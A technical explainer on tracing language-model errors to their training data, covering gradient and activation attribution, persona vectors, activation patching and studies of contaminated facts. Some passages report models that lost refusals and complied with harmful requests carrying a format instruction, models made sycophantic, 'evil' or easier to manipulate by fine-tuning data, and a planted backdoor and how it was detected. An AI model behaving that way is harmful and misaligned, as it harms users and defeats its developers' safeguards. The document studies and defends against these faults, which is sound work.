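Let *p* be the probability the model gives to a token. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, and its negative log-odds are −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Differentiating each with respect to *p* gives −1/*p* and −1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The chain rule multiplies both by the same gradient of *p*, so

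∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(negative log-odds).

A token's log-probability gradient points in the same direction as its log-odds gradient but is smaller. It is half the size when the token's probability is 0.5 and a hundredth of the size when the probability is 0.99.

Suppose 100 training documents answer a question, 99 of them with the same falsehood, and the model has learned to give that falsehood a probability of 0.99 and the true answer a probability of 0.01. The gradient at an answer token is scaled by one minus the token's probability, so the factor is 0.01 for each false document and 0.99 for the correct one. Gradient similarity will give the correct document a score 99 times as large as that of any false document, with the opposite sign, and the documents that taught the error will look almost irrelevant.

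In principle, the inverse Hessian corrects this. If one weight sets the log-odds of the false answer, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0099. The influence function then predicts that deleting one false document lowers the log-odds by 0.01 / (100 × 0.0099) = 0.0101. The true change, from ln 99 to ln 98, is almost the same. But gradient similarity and TracIn leave out the curvature, and damping can outweigh it. A λ of 0.1 would cut the predicted change to less than a tenth of the correct value.

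Even the exact predicted effect of removing one document is small, because the model would still learn the falsehood from the other 98. Someone debugging the model wants to find all 99. Log-odds gradients help because they give every document in the example a score of the same size, positive or negative depending on which answer it supports.

### Fictitious facts with known sources

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) with a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so it could only have learned each fact from the documents that stated it. In one task, a function with a made-up name always returned the same made-up value. In the other, a rule sent items to one of two queues based on a single property, such as whether a vehicle had stalled.

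A language model wrote the function documents in seven formats, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of them. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from one to 50 and measured recall, the share of a fact's *N* source documents that a method ranked in its top *N*. They also added distractors to some versions of the function task. These documents copied the test question's wording and gave the same answer, but for a different function.

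With one document for each of 50 functions, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents for each function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient methods' recall never exceeded 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's. On the queue rules, no gradient method's recall exceeded 0.32.

Yu and colleagues then scored individual tokens to find out why. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the standard methods average them with all the others. In one document about a queue rule, cross-entropy scored the item names highest, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gradients scored the queue names highest, and the document rose to 12th.

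They combined log-odds gradients with a second change, which was to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For gradient similarity on the function task, with 50 documents per function and distractors, the results were:

| Gradient used for training documents | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all versions of the benchmark. TrackStar gained the least and gradient similarity the most.

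These gains show that the methods became better at finding documents that state a fact, which isn't quite the same as finding those that caused the answer. A distractor contains the correct answer in the exact format of the question, so it may have made that answer more likely, but the benchmark would still count retrieving it as a mistake.

A retraining test on other data provides stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues removed the documents each method ranked highest from FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of factual training examples, and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with its log-odds version. Using log-odds gradients and restricting the score to the top tokens increased the drop from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Nearly all of the increase came from the log-odds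 gradients, since the token restriction changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction.

Someone using a gradient method on a confident error should therefore start with log-odds gradients. Choosing how many tokens to keep is harder without a known answer to check against, and the best number was higher on the queue task than on the function task. All the tests on CATT used single-token answers, so they don't show how well the changes work for a longer false explanation.

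### Retraining without the target data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether gradient methods work on pretraining data, where nobody has planted the facts. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, they then did the following:

1. They removed the sentences that contained the property and trained a second model on what remained.
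2. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably taught those.
3. They ranked a sample of about five million sentences from the full corpus by influence on each item, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

Four of the properties were grammatical, and the fifth was a fact linking two entities, such as a country and its capital. The rankings used the influence contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct version of a test item minus its influence on an incorrect version. In debugging, the corresponding contrast is between the false answer and the true one. The table gives the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the final correction).

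| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negative | "Which girls ran?", "not … anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |
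| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | The same kind | Up to 26% |

Even with the best method, between 14% and 74% of the "influential" sentences lacked the property. Many were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a model can learn from "The boy hurt his knee", which also has a pronoun that must agree with "the boy".

Factual results were harder to interpret. When K-FAC ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten results mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Anyone who sees many fragments at the top of a list should try scoring without that scaling.

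The retraining suggests that models learn facts from many scattered sentences. The Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus mentioned often enough to test. The model trained without the supporting sentences missed 261 of these but got about 160 others right that the full model had missed, partly because removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so chance probably caused some of the losses and some of the gains. If so, some of the 261 facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and the methods may have been right to rank other sentences higher.

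K-FAC was the best of the three methods on all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, the word-matching formula from the previous section, beat all three on reflexive pronouns with a score of 100%. It matched the best gradient method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. BM25 scored low on facts partly because the contrast cancels every word that the two versions share and leaves only the name of the answer. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences against the correct version alone.

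### Gradients or text search

Text search usually outperforms gradient methods when the error has distinctive words. BM25 did well throughout CATT because the function names and properties appeared in both the questions and the source documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) also found that text search did better, using a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia summaries. The researchers took one training step on each method's top-ranked passage for a generated sentence and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The change averaged 159% for BM25, 4% for TrackStar and 2% for a random passage. This test may favour text search, since training on a near-copy of a sentence raises that sentence's probability even if the original model didn't learn it from that passage.

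The result was the opposite for an author's style, which, like a faulty rule, has no particular words to search for. For a model trained on literary texts, the researchers used their own gradient method, which nudges the model towards and away from a generated passage and finds the training texts whose loss changes most. A training step on the method's top 20 texts changed the passage's probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25's. Removing the method's top texts and retraining also raised the loss more than removing BM25's did, though this check covered only four passages.

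A document can also match an answer without having affected the model. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on text that contained copies of mathematics problems from a benchmark. A method that compares texts by their meaning found the copies for 90% of the problems that the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not. Its matches showed which problems were in the data, but not which ones the model had memorised. The gradient method LoGra found only 62% of the copies, compared with 1% expected by chance, but its scores depend on the model as well as the text.

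The advantage of gradients nearly disappears on pretraining data, however. Dagli and colleagues pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and tested how well several methods predicted the effect of removing data. LoGra's predictions had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.13 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for a word-matching method similar to BM25. LoGra would have taken an estimated 52 hours on the largest model, and word matching about eight. Their own method, which uses activations and is covered in the next section, had the highest correlation, 0.16 to 0.18. None of these correlations is high enough to justify deleting a document because of its score.

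Text search is an unreliable substitute for gradients and a risky first filter. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that gradient rankings agreed very little with those based on wording or meaning. They advise against using one kind of method to preselect examples for another. Anders and colleagues instead suggest searching with BM25 first, although the 11% overlap they measured means that BM25's list missed most of the influential documents. Preselecting with BM25 makes sense for a specific false claim, because the examples that caused it probably share its words, but it could discard every example behind a faulty rule.

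The best choice depends on the error and on what the developer has kept:

| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim with distinctive names or numbers | Text search | It is cheap, and often more accurate |
| A faulty rule, habit or style learned in fine-tuning | EK-FAC with log-odds gradients | There is nothing specific to search for, and scoring a small dataset takes only a few passes |
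| A few suspect batches of data | Retraining without each batch | This measures the effect directly, at the cost of one run per batch |
| One important answer from a short, fully recorded run | MAGIC | It is the most accurate method, but costs three to five runs |
| An error from pretraining | Bisection, then text search within the interval | Gradient scores over a whole pretraining run are unreliable |

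If there are only four suspect batches, retraining once without each batch (the third row) takes about as much compute as one MAGIC query, and the result doesn't depend on a linear estimate. Gradient methods are worth using mainly when there are too many candidates to test one by one.

Gradient methods still produce only a list of candidates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting examples or giving them more weight. To check a list, a debugger can remove the top-ranked group and retrain, then do the same with an equally large random group from the same source, using several seeds for each. For example, the false answer's probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.40 without the top-ranked group, but only to 0.88 without the random one. If the gap is much larger than the variation between seeds,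 the top-ranked group helped to cause the error. If both removals lower the probability to about 0.40, the ranking did no better than random selection.

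## Tracing behaviour to data through the network's activations

Gradient methods compare how two texts would change a network's weights. Comparing the activations the texts produce takes less computation. A debugger represents the unwanted behaviour and each training example as directions in the network's activations, then ranks the examples by how closely their directions match the behaviour's. Researchers have used this method to trace a fault in a publicly released model to its training data.

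### Turning a behaviour into a direction

Averaging one layer's activations over all the tokens of a response gives a list of numbers, and the difference between two responses' lists is a direction. If one response complies with a harmful request and another refuses it, subtracting the refusal's list from the compliant one's gives the direction from refusing to complying.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *b* and *d* agree:

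cos(*b*, *d*) = *b* · *d* / (|*b*| |*d*|).

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with an average of (4, 0) for the complying response and (1, 4) for the refusal. The behaviour's direction would be (3, −4). In preference data, where each example has an accepted and a rejected response, some pairs might score as follows:

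| Training pair | Accepted minus rejected | Similarity to (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies, rejected one refuses | (3, −3) | 0.99 |
| Both comply, accepted response is longer | (4, 3) | 0 |
| Accepted response refuses, rejected one complies | (−3, 4) | −1 |

The method requires the behaviour to correspond to a roughly constant direction in the activations. This holds for many broad behaviours, such as refusing, but may not hold for a particular false fact.

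### Lost refusals in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied this method to OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Its developers had published the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after preference training.

The fault arose unintentionally during training. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the later one sometimes complied if the request included a harmless formatting instruction. The later checkpoint always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95% of attempts when "(no more than 50 words)" was added. Across 120 requests of this kind from real users, it gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. The fault was a partial loss of refusals, and the study didn't test whether the method can trace learned false facts.

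The preference data contained 378,341 pairs. Its developers had collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, they labelled the best-graded response as accepted and a random other response as rejected. In some pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one was a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault in five steps:

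1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without a format instruction. They kept the 150 requests for which only the later checkpoint, and only with the instruction, produced anything harmful.
2. For each of these requests, they ran the harmful response and the earlier checkpoint's harmless one through the earlier checkpoint. Subtracting the average activations gave a behaviour vector, *b* = *a*(prompt, harmful response) − *a*(prompt, harmless response). They then averaged the 150 vectors.
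3. They added the average vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations at layer 20. Harmful responses rose from about 0% to 29% on requests with a format instruction, but barely changed on requests without one. The vector therefore captured this fault rather than harmfulness in general.
4. They computed a vector for every training pair, *d* = *a*(prompt, accepted response) − *a*(prompt, rejected response), again using the earlier checkpoint.
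5. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of *b* and *d*.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, summarises the pairs at both ends of the ranking. In each of the top five pairs, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of the requests were fairly mild, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each of the bottom five, the accepted response refused, in one case a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The ranking separated compliance from refusal, whether or not the refusal was sensible.

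### What retraining showed

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. They compared their ranking with one from LESS, a gradient method, and one from a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each change, compared with 7.6% for the original data:

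| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Removing the top 30,000 pairs in the activation ranking cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping them instead cut harmful responses by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut harmful responses by only 13%.

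The activation method's lead depends on how much data a developer changes. Both other methods did better than it when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Removing 12,000 pairs with the gradient ranking worked almost as well as removing 30,000 with the activation ranking. The two random removals gave 8.2% and 6.7%, which suggests that results can differ by more than a percentage point by chance. The published error margins cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

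Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut harmful responses by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction probably came from disturbing the preference data in general. Swapping also lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, whichever ranking the researchers used. Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following.

The researchers also looked for the source models responsible by calculating, for each of the 20, the share of its accepted responses that were in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from the four models with the highest shares. This cut harmful responses by about 84%, to 1.2%, using a variant that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 behaviour vectors. With the averaged vector, the reduction was 69%.

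These results don't prove that the four models were the main source of the harmful behaviour. Goodfire notes that each ranking method picked a different four, and removing any of these sets cut harmful responses by more than half. The four models whose removal gave the 84% reduction had written about a quarter of all accepted responses, while the four picked by the judge had written only 8%, and removing them gave a 60% reduction. A fair comparison would also remove four models at random, or an equal amount of data.

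Ranking all the pairs with the activation method took 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests, which required sampling and scoring 3.2 million responses. The scoring alone would have cost roughly $2,000 at the judge's price per response. The gradient method used the same requests, but the judge didn't need them. The activation method is therefore cheapest when a developer already has good examples of the fault or wants to screen several datasets for it.

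### From persona vectors to Concept Influence

Pretraining documents and ordinary fine-tuning examples have no rejected response to subtract. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, offer a way round this. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. To screen a training example with prompt *x* and answer *y*, a debugger has the model write its own answer *y*′ and computes

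projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *v* is the persona vector. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. A simpler version, the vector filter, uses only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*), so the model doesn't have to write anything.

*DataShield* (2026) uses a similar score with a direction for compliance. It uses the activations at the prompt's last token in place of the model's own answer, so it doesn't need to generate text. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made them much easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved their safety.

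*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects these scores to the influence function. In that formula, *m* is usually the loss on a test answer, but the paper sets *m* = *v* · *a*(*x*), the strength of a concept in the network's activations. If we ignore the curvature and the way each input's activations depend on the weights, the formula reduces to *v* · ∇ₐ*L*, which measures how strongly the loss on the training example pulls the activations along *v*. The projection difference is a rough estimate of that pull, and the vector filter is a rougher one.

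Using a concept as the target helps because the loss on a test answer depends on every word in it. In one example, a fine-tuned model's answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. An ordinary influence function identified groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence identified groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which were closer to the behaviour being investigated.

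Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four fine-tuning sets, each half sound and half bad. The bad halves were extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They ranked the examples, removed different proportions of them, retrained the models, and had another model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

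On the Qwen model, Concept Influence reduced the "evil" score most on all four sets. The two simpler methods, the projection difference and the vector filter, often came close, and the projection difference reduced sycophancy most on the opinions and medical sets. But both were less reliable on the mathematics set, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. One wrong solution in that set doubled a number that should have been halved. The test on this set comes closest to contamination with factual errors, but its target was still a character trait, so it doesn't show which examples would make a model worse at mathematics.

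The simpler methods were much faster. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, and Concept Influence 1,170, about the same as an ordinary influence function. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function also require estimating the curvature first.

The vector filter did best overall on a real fine-tuning set written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% was toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

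### Tracing one part of the network

A debugger who knows which part of a network produces an error can trace that part to the training data, instead of tracing the whole behaviour. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the influence function to do this. They replace *m* with a measure of how well the part performs its function, and calculate the gradients and curvature only for that part's weights.

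The researchers tested the method mainly on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the researchers scored all the training data from the period when these heads form for influence. They then reran that period with the original data order and random seed, removing or duplicating high-influence examples that made up at most 10% of the data.

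Leaving the influential examples out of training delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. A developer who removed all such text as junk might slow the learning of a useful ability.

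The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential examples. They also continued to develop when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the examples from training during the period. So when a pattern runs throughout a corpus, deleting the most influential examples may only make the network learn it later. This could also apply to a faulty rule that thousands of documents support, but Chen and colleagues studied only useful heads.

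Their work also suggests that a very small model can help with the search. They had a language model describe the patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's influential examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score of the 160-million-parameter model by 10%, compared with 3% for text based on the larger model's own influential examples. For models with one and seven billion parameters, they inspected the top-ranked examples but did not retrain.

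Usually, nobody knows which part is responsible at the start. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore trace training examples to a simple formula that approximates the behaviour. They studied refusals in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features, gave them 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a regression that predicts refusal from these features:

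*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*.

*X* holds the feature values for each prompt, *Y* the log-probability that the model starts its reply with "I can't", and *W* the weight of each feature. The term λ*I* keeps the weights from growing too large. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took one training step and calculated how *W* would change, both because the features changed and because refusal became more or less likely.

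This can reveal side effects of individual examples. For instance, training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended, but also the link between refusal and a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups.

However, the formula approximates the model poorly. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64% to 70% of prompts, and on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts it was only 1.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common answer. Removing examples that the method flagged and people then reviewed raised the model's accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine answers out of 200. Fully automatic removal gained one answer. The model had scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning, though its errors then were mostly failures to refuse. Habibi and colleagues did not test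 removing the same number of examples at random, and they used only one random seed.

### When the direction measures something else

A direction can pick up the style of the training text along with the fault, or instead of it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features that, when strengthened, made four open models give harmful answers, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top-ranked documents for some features were stories about villains and domination, but those for the sarcasm features were on unrelated subjects and shared a mocking tone.

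A strong match was not enough to cause the behaviour. For three of the features, the researchers turned the best-matching human-written documents into pairs of prompts and responses, kept their content and tone, and fine-tuned the models on them. This didn't reliably make the models harmful, and many of their answers became incoherent. The researchers then had a language model write new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. After training on these, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on similar text inspired by random documents. The subject matter contributed, but so did the format or the machine-written wording.

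Persona vectors can detect false statements to some extent. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. Persona vectors could partly reveal this danger before training, because the more wrong the answers in the data were, the higher they scored for dishonesty and overconfidence.

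The scores were less informative when the researchers changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 false facts, they produced two sets of training answers, one by telling the model to assert the false fact and the other by describing a world in which the fact was true. The first set did more harm for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two sets had similar persona vector scores.

Both sets did score higher for dishonesty than matching answers that gave the true fact, which is encouraging for someone searching for false data. But someone debugging a model rarely has a true version of each suspect example, and without one, differences in wording could hide the difference in scores. The researchers also chose facts for which the model already strongly preferred the truth. If a model never learned the correct fact, its activations may not show that the claim is false.

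Even a direction that captures the right behaviour measures only similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its search for similar training examples as a report on the model's representations and makes no claim about cause. Schoenegger and Roth found that influence rankings based on internal activations agreed little with those based on gradients, and that the amount of agreement depended more on the task than on the model. Tracing behaviour to pretraining data is harder still, since even the activation method of Dagli and colleagues, the best in their comparison, predicted the results of retraining only weakly.

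### Finding faults that nobody suspected

All these rankings require a description of the behaviour, or at least the part of the network behind it. Clustering partly removes this requirement. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users and computed a vector for the difference between the two checkpoints' responses to each. They compared these vectors with those of random training pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs by their patterns of similarity.

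Several groups matched real changes in OLMo 2. After preference training, the model used about six times as many bold-text markers, and its average reply to a greeting grew from 20 tokens to 34. Another group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with training pairs that rewarded compliance. In the later OLMo 3 model, the same procedure revealed a weakness to harmful role-play requests. The rate of harmful responses to that group's prompts rose from 39% to 70% during preference training.

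A person still has to read the groups and recognise the problem. Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found the format-instruction fault, which the researchers first noticed because many user requests had the same unusual form. Each map also covered only a few hundred prompts. A habit that affects many answers will probably show up in a sample of that size, but a single false fact usually won't, because no prompt is likely to be about it.

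Kowal and colleagues studied a 33-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features that appeared only after the backdoor training, then ranked training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The researchers needed the model from before the backdoor training and a separate set of clean data, but they didn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour.

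## Locating the error inside the network

A debugger can also look for the parts of a network that produce a false answer. Most tools for this compare the contaminated network with a clean one of the same design and show where the two begin to differ. Researchers disagree about whether that is the best place to repair the error.

### What each tool takes in and shows

At every position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix. This gives every possible next token a score, or logit, which the network converts into a probability. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

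The logit lens carries out that last step early. It takes the hidden state after layer ℓ, skips the remaining layers and applies the output matrix at once. The difference

Δ(ℓ) = logit(true answer) − logit(false answer)

shows which answer the network favours at that depth. Readings from early layers are unreliable, because the hidden state may not yet be in a form that the output matrix can interpret. The lens also covers only the first token of each answer.

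Activation patching tests whether a difference between two networks affects the answer. The debugger runs the same prompt through the clean and the contaminated network, copies the clean hidden state at one layer into the contaminated run, and lets the later layers finish the calculation. If the contaminated network then gives the true answer, the copied state was enough to restore it.

Head ablation requires only the contaminated network. The debugger sets the output of one attention head to zero and measures how the true answer's probability changes relative to the false one's. If this relative probability falls, the head was supporting the true answer. If it rises, the head was helping to produce the error.

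Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a whole layer in two networks. For each network, a program makes a table of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables after the program subtracts the averages. A score of 1 means both networks treat the same pairs of prompts as similar. A low score shows that training changed the layer, but not that the change affected any answer.

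The debugger interprets a feature from a sparse autoencoder by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what it represents. The debugger then adds or removes the feature while the network runs and checks whether the answer changes.

### A patching example

Suppose a prompt asks which animal runs fastest, and contaminated training has taught the network to answer "tiger". The log-likelihood difference is

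ΔLL = ln P(cheetah) − ln P(tiger).

This is the measure *m* from checkpoint bisection with its sign reversed, so a positive value now means that the network prefers the truth. Patching might give these invented figures:

| Run | P(cheetah) | P(tiger) | ΔLL | Gain from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 | |
| Contaminated network | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | |
| Clean state copied in at layer 10 | 0.12 | 0.66 | −1.70 | 0.24 |
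| Clean state copied in at layer 24 | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.20 | 1.75 |
| Clean state copied in at layer 33 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 2.35 |

Only the patch at layer 33 rescues the answer, meaning that it raises ΔLL from below zero to at least zero. The patch at layer 24 removes most of the error's lead, but the network still gives "tiger" the higher likelihood. The gains are therefore worth recording as well as the rescues.

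A patch at layer 33 replaces everything the first 33 layers wrote at that position, so it can rescue the answer even when the error came from an earlier layer. A patch after the last layer leaves only the output matrix to run, so it should nearly always restore the clean network's answer. The layers where the gain rises are a better clue to the error's location than a rescue at any single layer. Here, most of the rise comes between layers 10 and 24, which suggests that those layers bring most of the falsehood into the final position.

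### False facts in Qwen2.5

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used these tools to follow false facts as networks learned them. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal or "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. GPT-5 proposed the false answers, and people checked them.

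The training text stated each fact in the style of an encyclopaedia, a news report, a forum, a social media post or an academic article. In different runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples gave the false version. The corpora contained only these examples. Training lasted 12,000 steps of four sequences each, or roughly 900 sequences per fact, a much higher concentration than a falsehood would have in an ordinary update.

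| False share of the training examples | False answers, all model sizes | Average Δ at the last layer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Above 55%, up to about 64% | −7.3 |

Ambiguous answers, which matched neither candidate, mostly stayed between 25% and 35% of the total. The contamination therefore replaced true answers with false ones without noticeably increasing the share of ambiguous ones, which fits the earlier argument about frequencies.

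Facts about common, concrete things shifted more than specialised ones. Familiarity evidently did not protect a fact once the new text contradicted it.

Churina and colleagues found that preferences often stayed stable over many checkpoints, then moved quickly to the false answer. With entirely false data, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or at most about a million tokens. Abrupt changes suit checkpoint bisection, but some of the abruptness may come from the measure, because ΔLL can fall gradually for a long time before it crosses zero and the answer counts as false.

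On standard tests, scores for commonsense reasoning fell sharply. The false content was mainly responsible, since a control run on true examples produced only a small decline. But the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for truthfulness and alignment barely changed in most conditions.

### False justifications that fell apart

Churina and colleagues also gave the models their own false answers and asked for the reasoning. Checkpoints from the first few hundred steps produced fluent explanations. One 7-billion-parameter model said that helium's atomic number is 4 because helium has four protons, when it actually has two. Another checkpoint of that model justified 5 × 6 = 25 by describing repeated addition correctly and then giving the wrong total. A smaller model that had learned to name the *Lusitania* as the "unsinkable" ship of 1912 described the *Titanic*'s story as the *Lusitania*'s, including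 the death toll.

Beyond about 1,000 steps, the false answers remained but the explanations broke down. The reply about 5 × 6 repeated the equation ten times. Another reply still gave Marseille as the capital of France but included a request for advice on where to stay there. Step-by-step reasoning deteriorated in the same way.

Churina and colleagues interpret the early explanations as evidence that training had changed the models' internal representation of the facts. The test can't show this, because the prompt supplied the false answer and models often write reasons for answers they are given. The later breakdown may have come as much from thousands of steps on a very narrow corpus as from the falsehoods in it. Someone debugging a model can find that different checkpoints give the same wrong answer with a good explanation, a bad one or none at all.

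### Where the false answers took over

The logit lens showed the clearest damage near the end of the network. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the average preference for the truth collapsed from about layer 25 when at least half the examples were false. In the cheetah example, the contaminated model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 26, then reached a difference of −11.5 at the last layer. An early checkpoint ended at +4.5 on the same question.

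The layer at which the preference reversed varied widely between facts. It was as early as layer 9 when the question was about zebras and the false answer was "okapi". Early readings need caution because, at layer 0, the final position holds only the embedding of the prompt's last token. No attention head has yet brought in any information about the question, so the lens's lead of about 18 for "cheetah" at that layer can't reflect knowledge of which animal is fastest. Churina and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a sign of correct knowledge.

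Ablation also showed that a few heads in the later layers of the 3-billion-parameter model had most of the effect. In the half-billion-parameter model, some influential heads were much earlier, including in layer 1. CKA remained high overall but fell in the earliest and last layers. With entirely false data, the early drop was much larger than at the other doses, so the changes extended beyond the layers where the false answer became visible.

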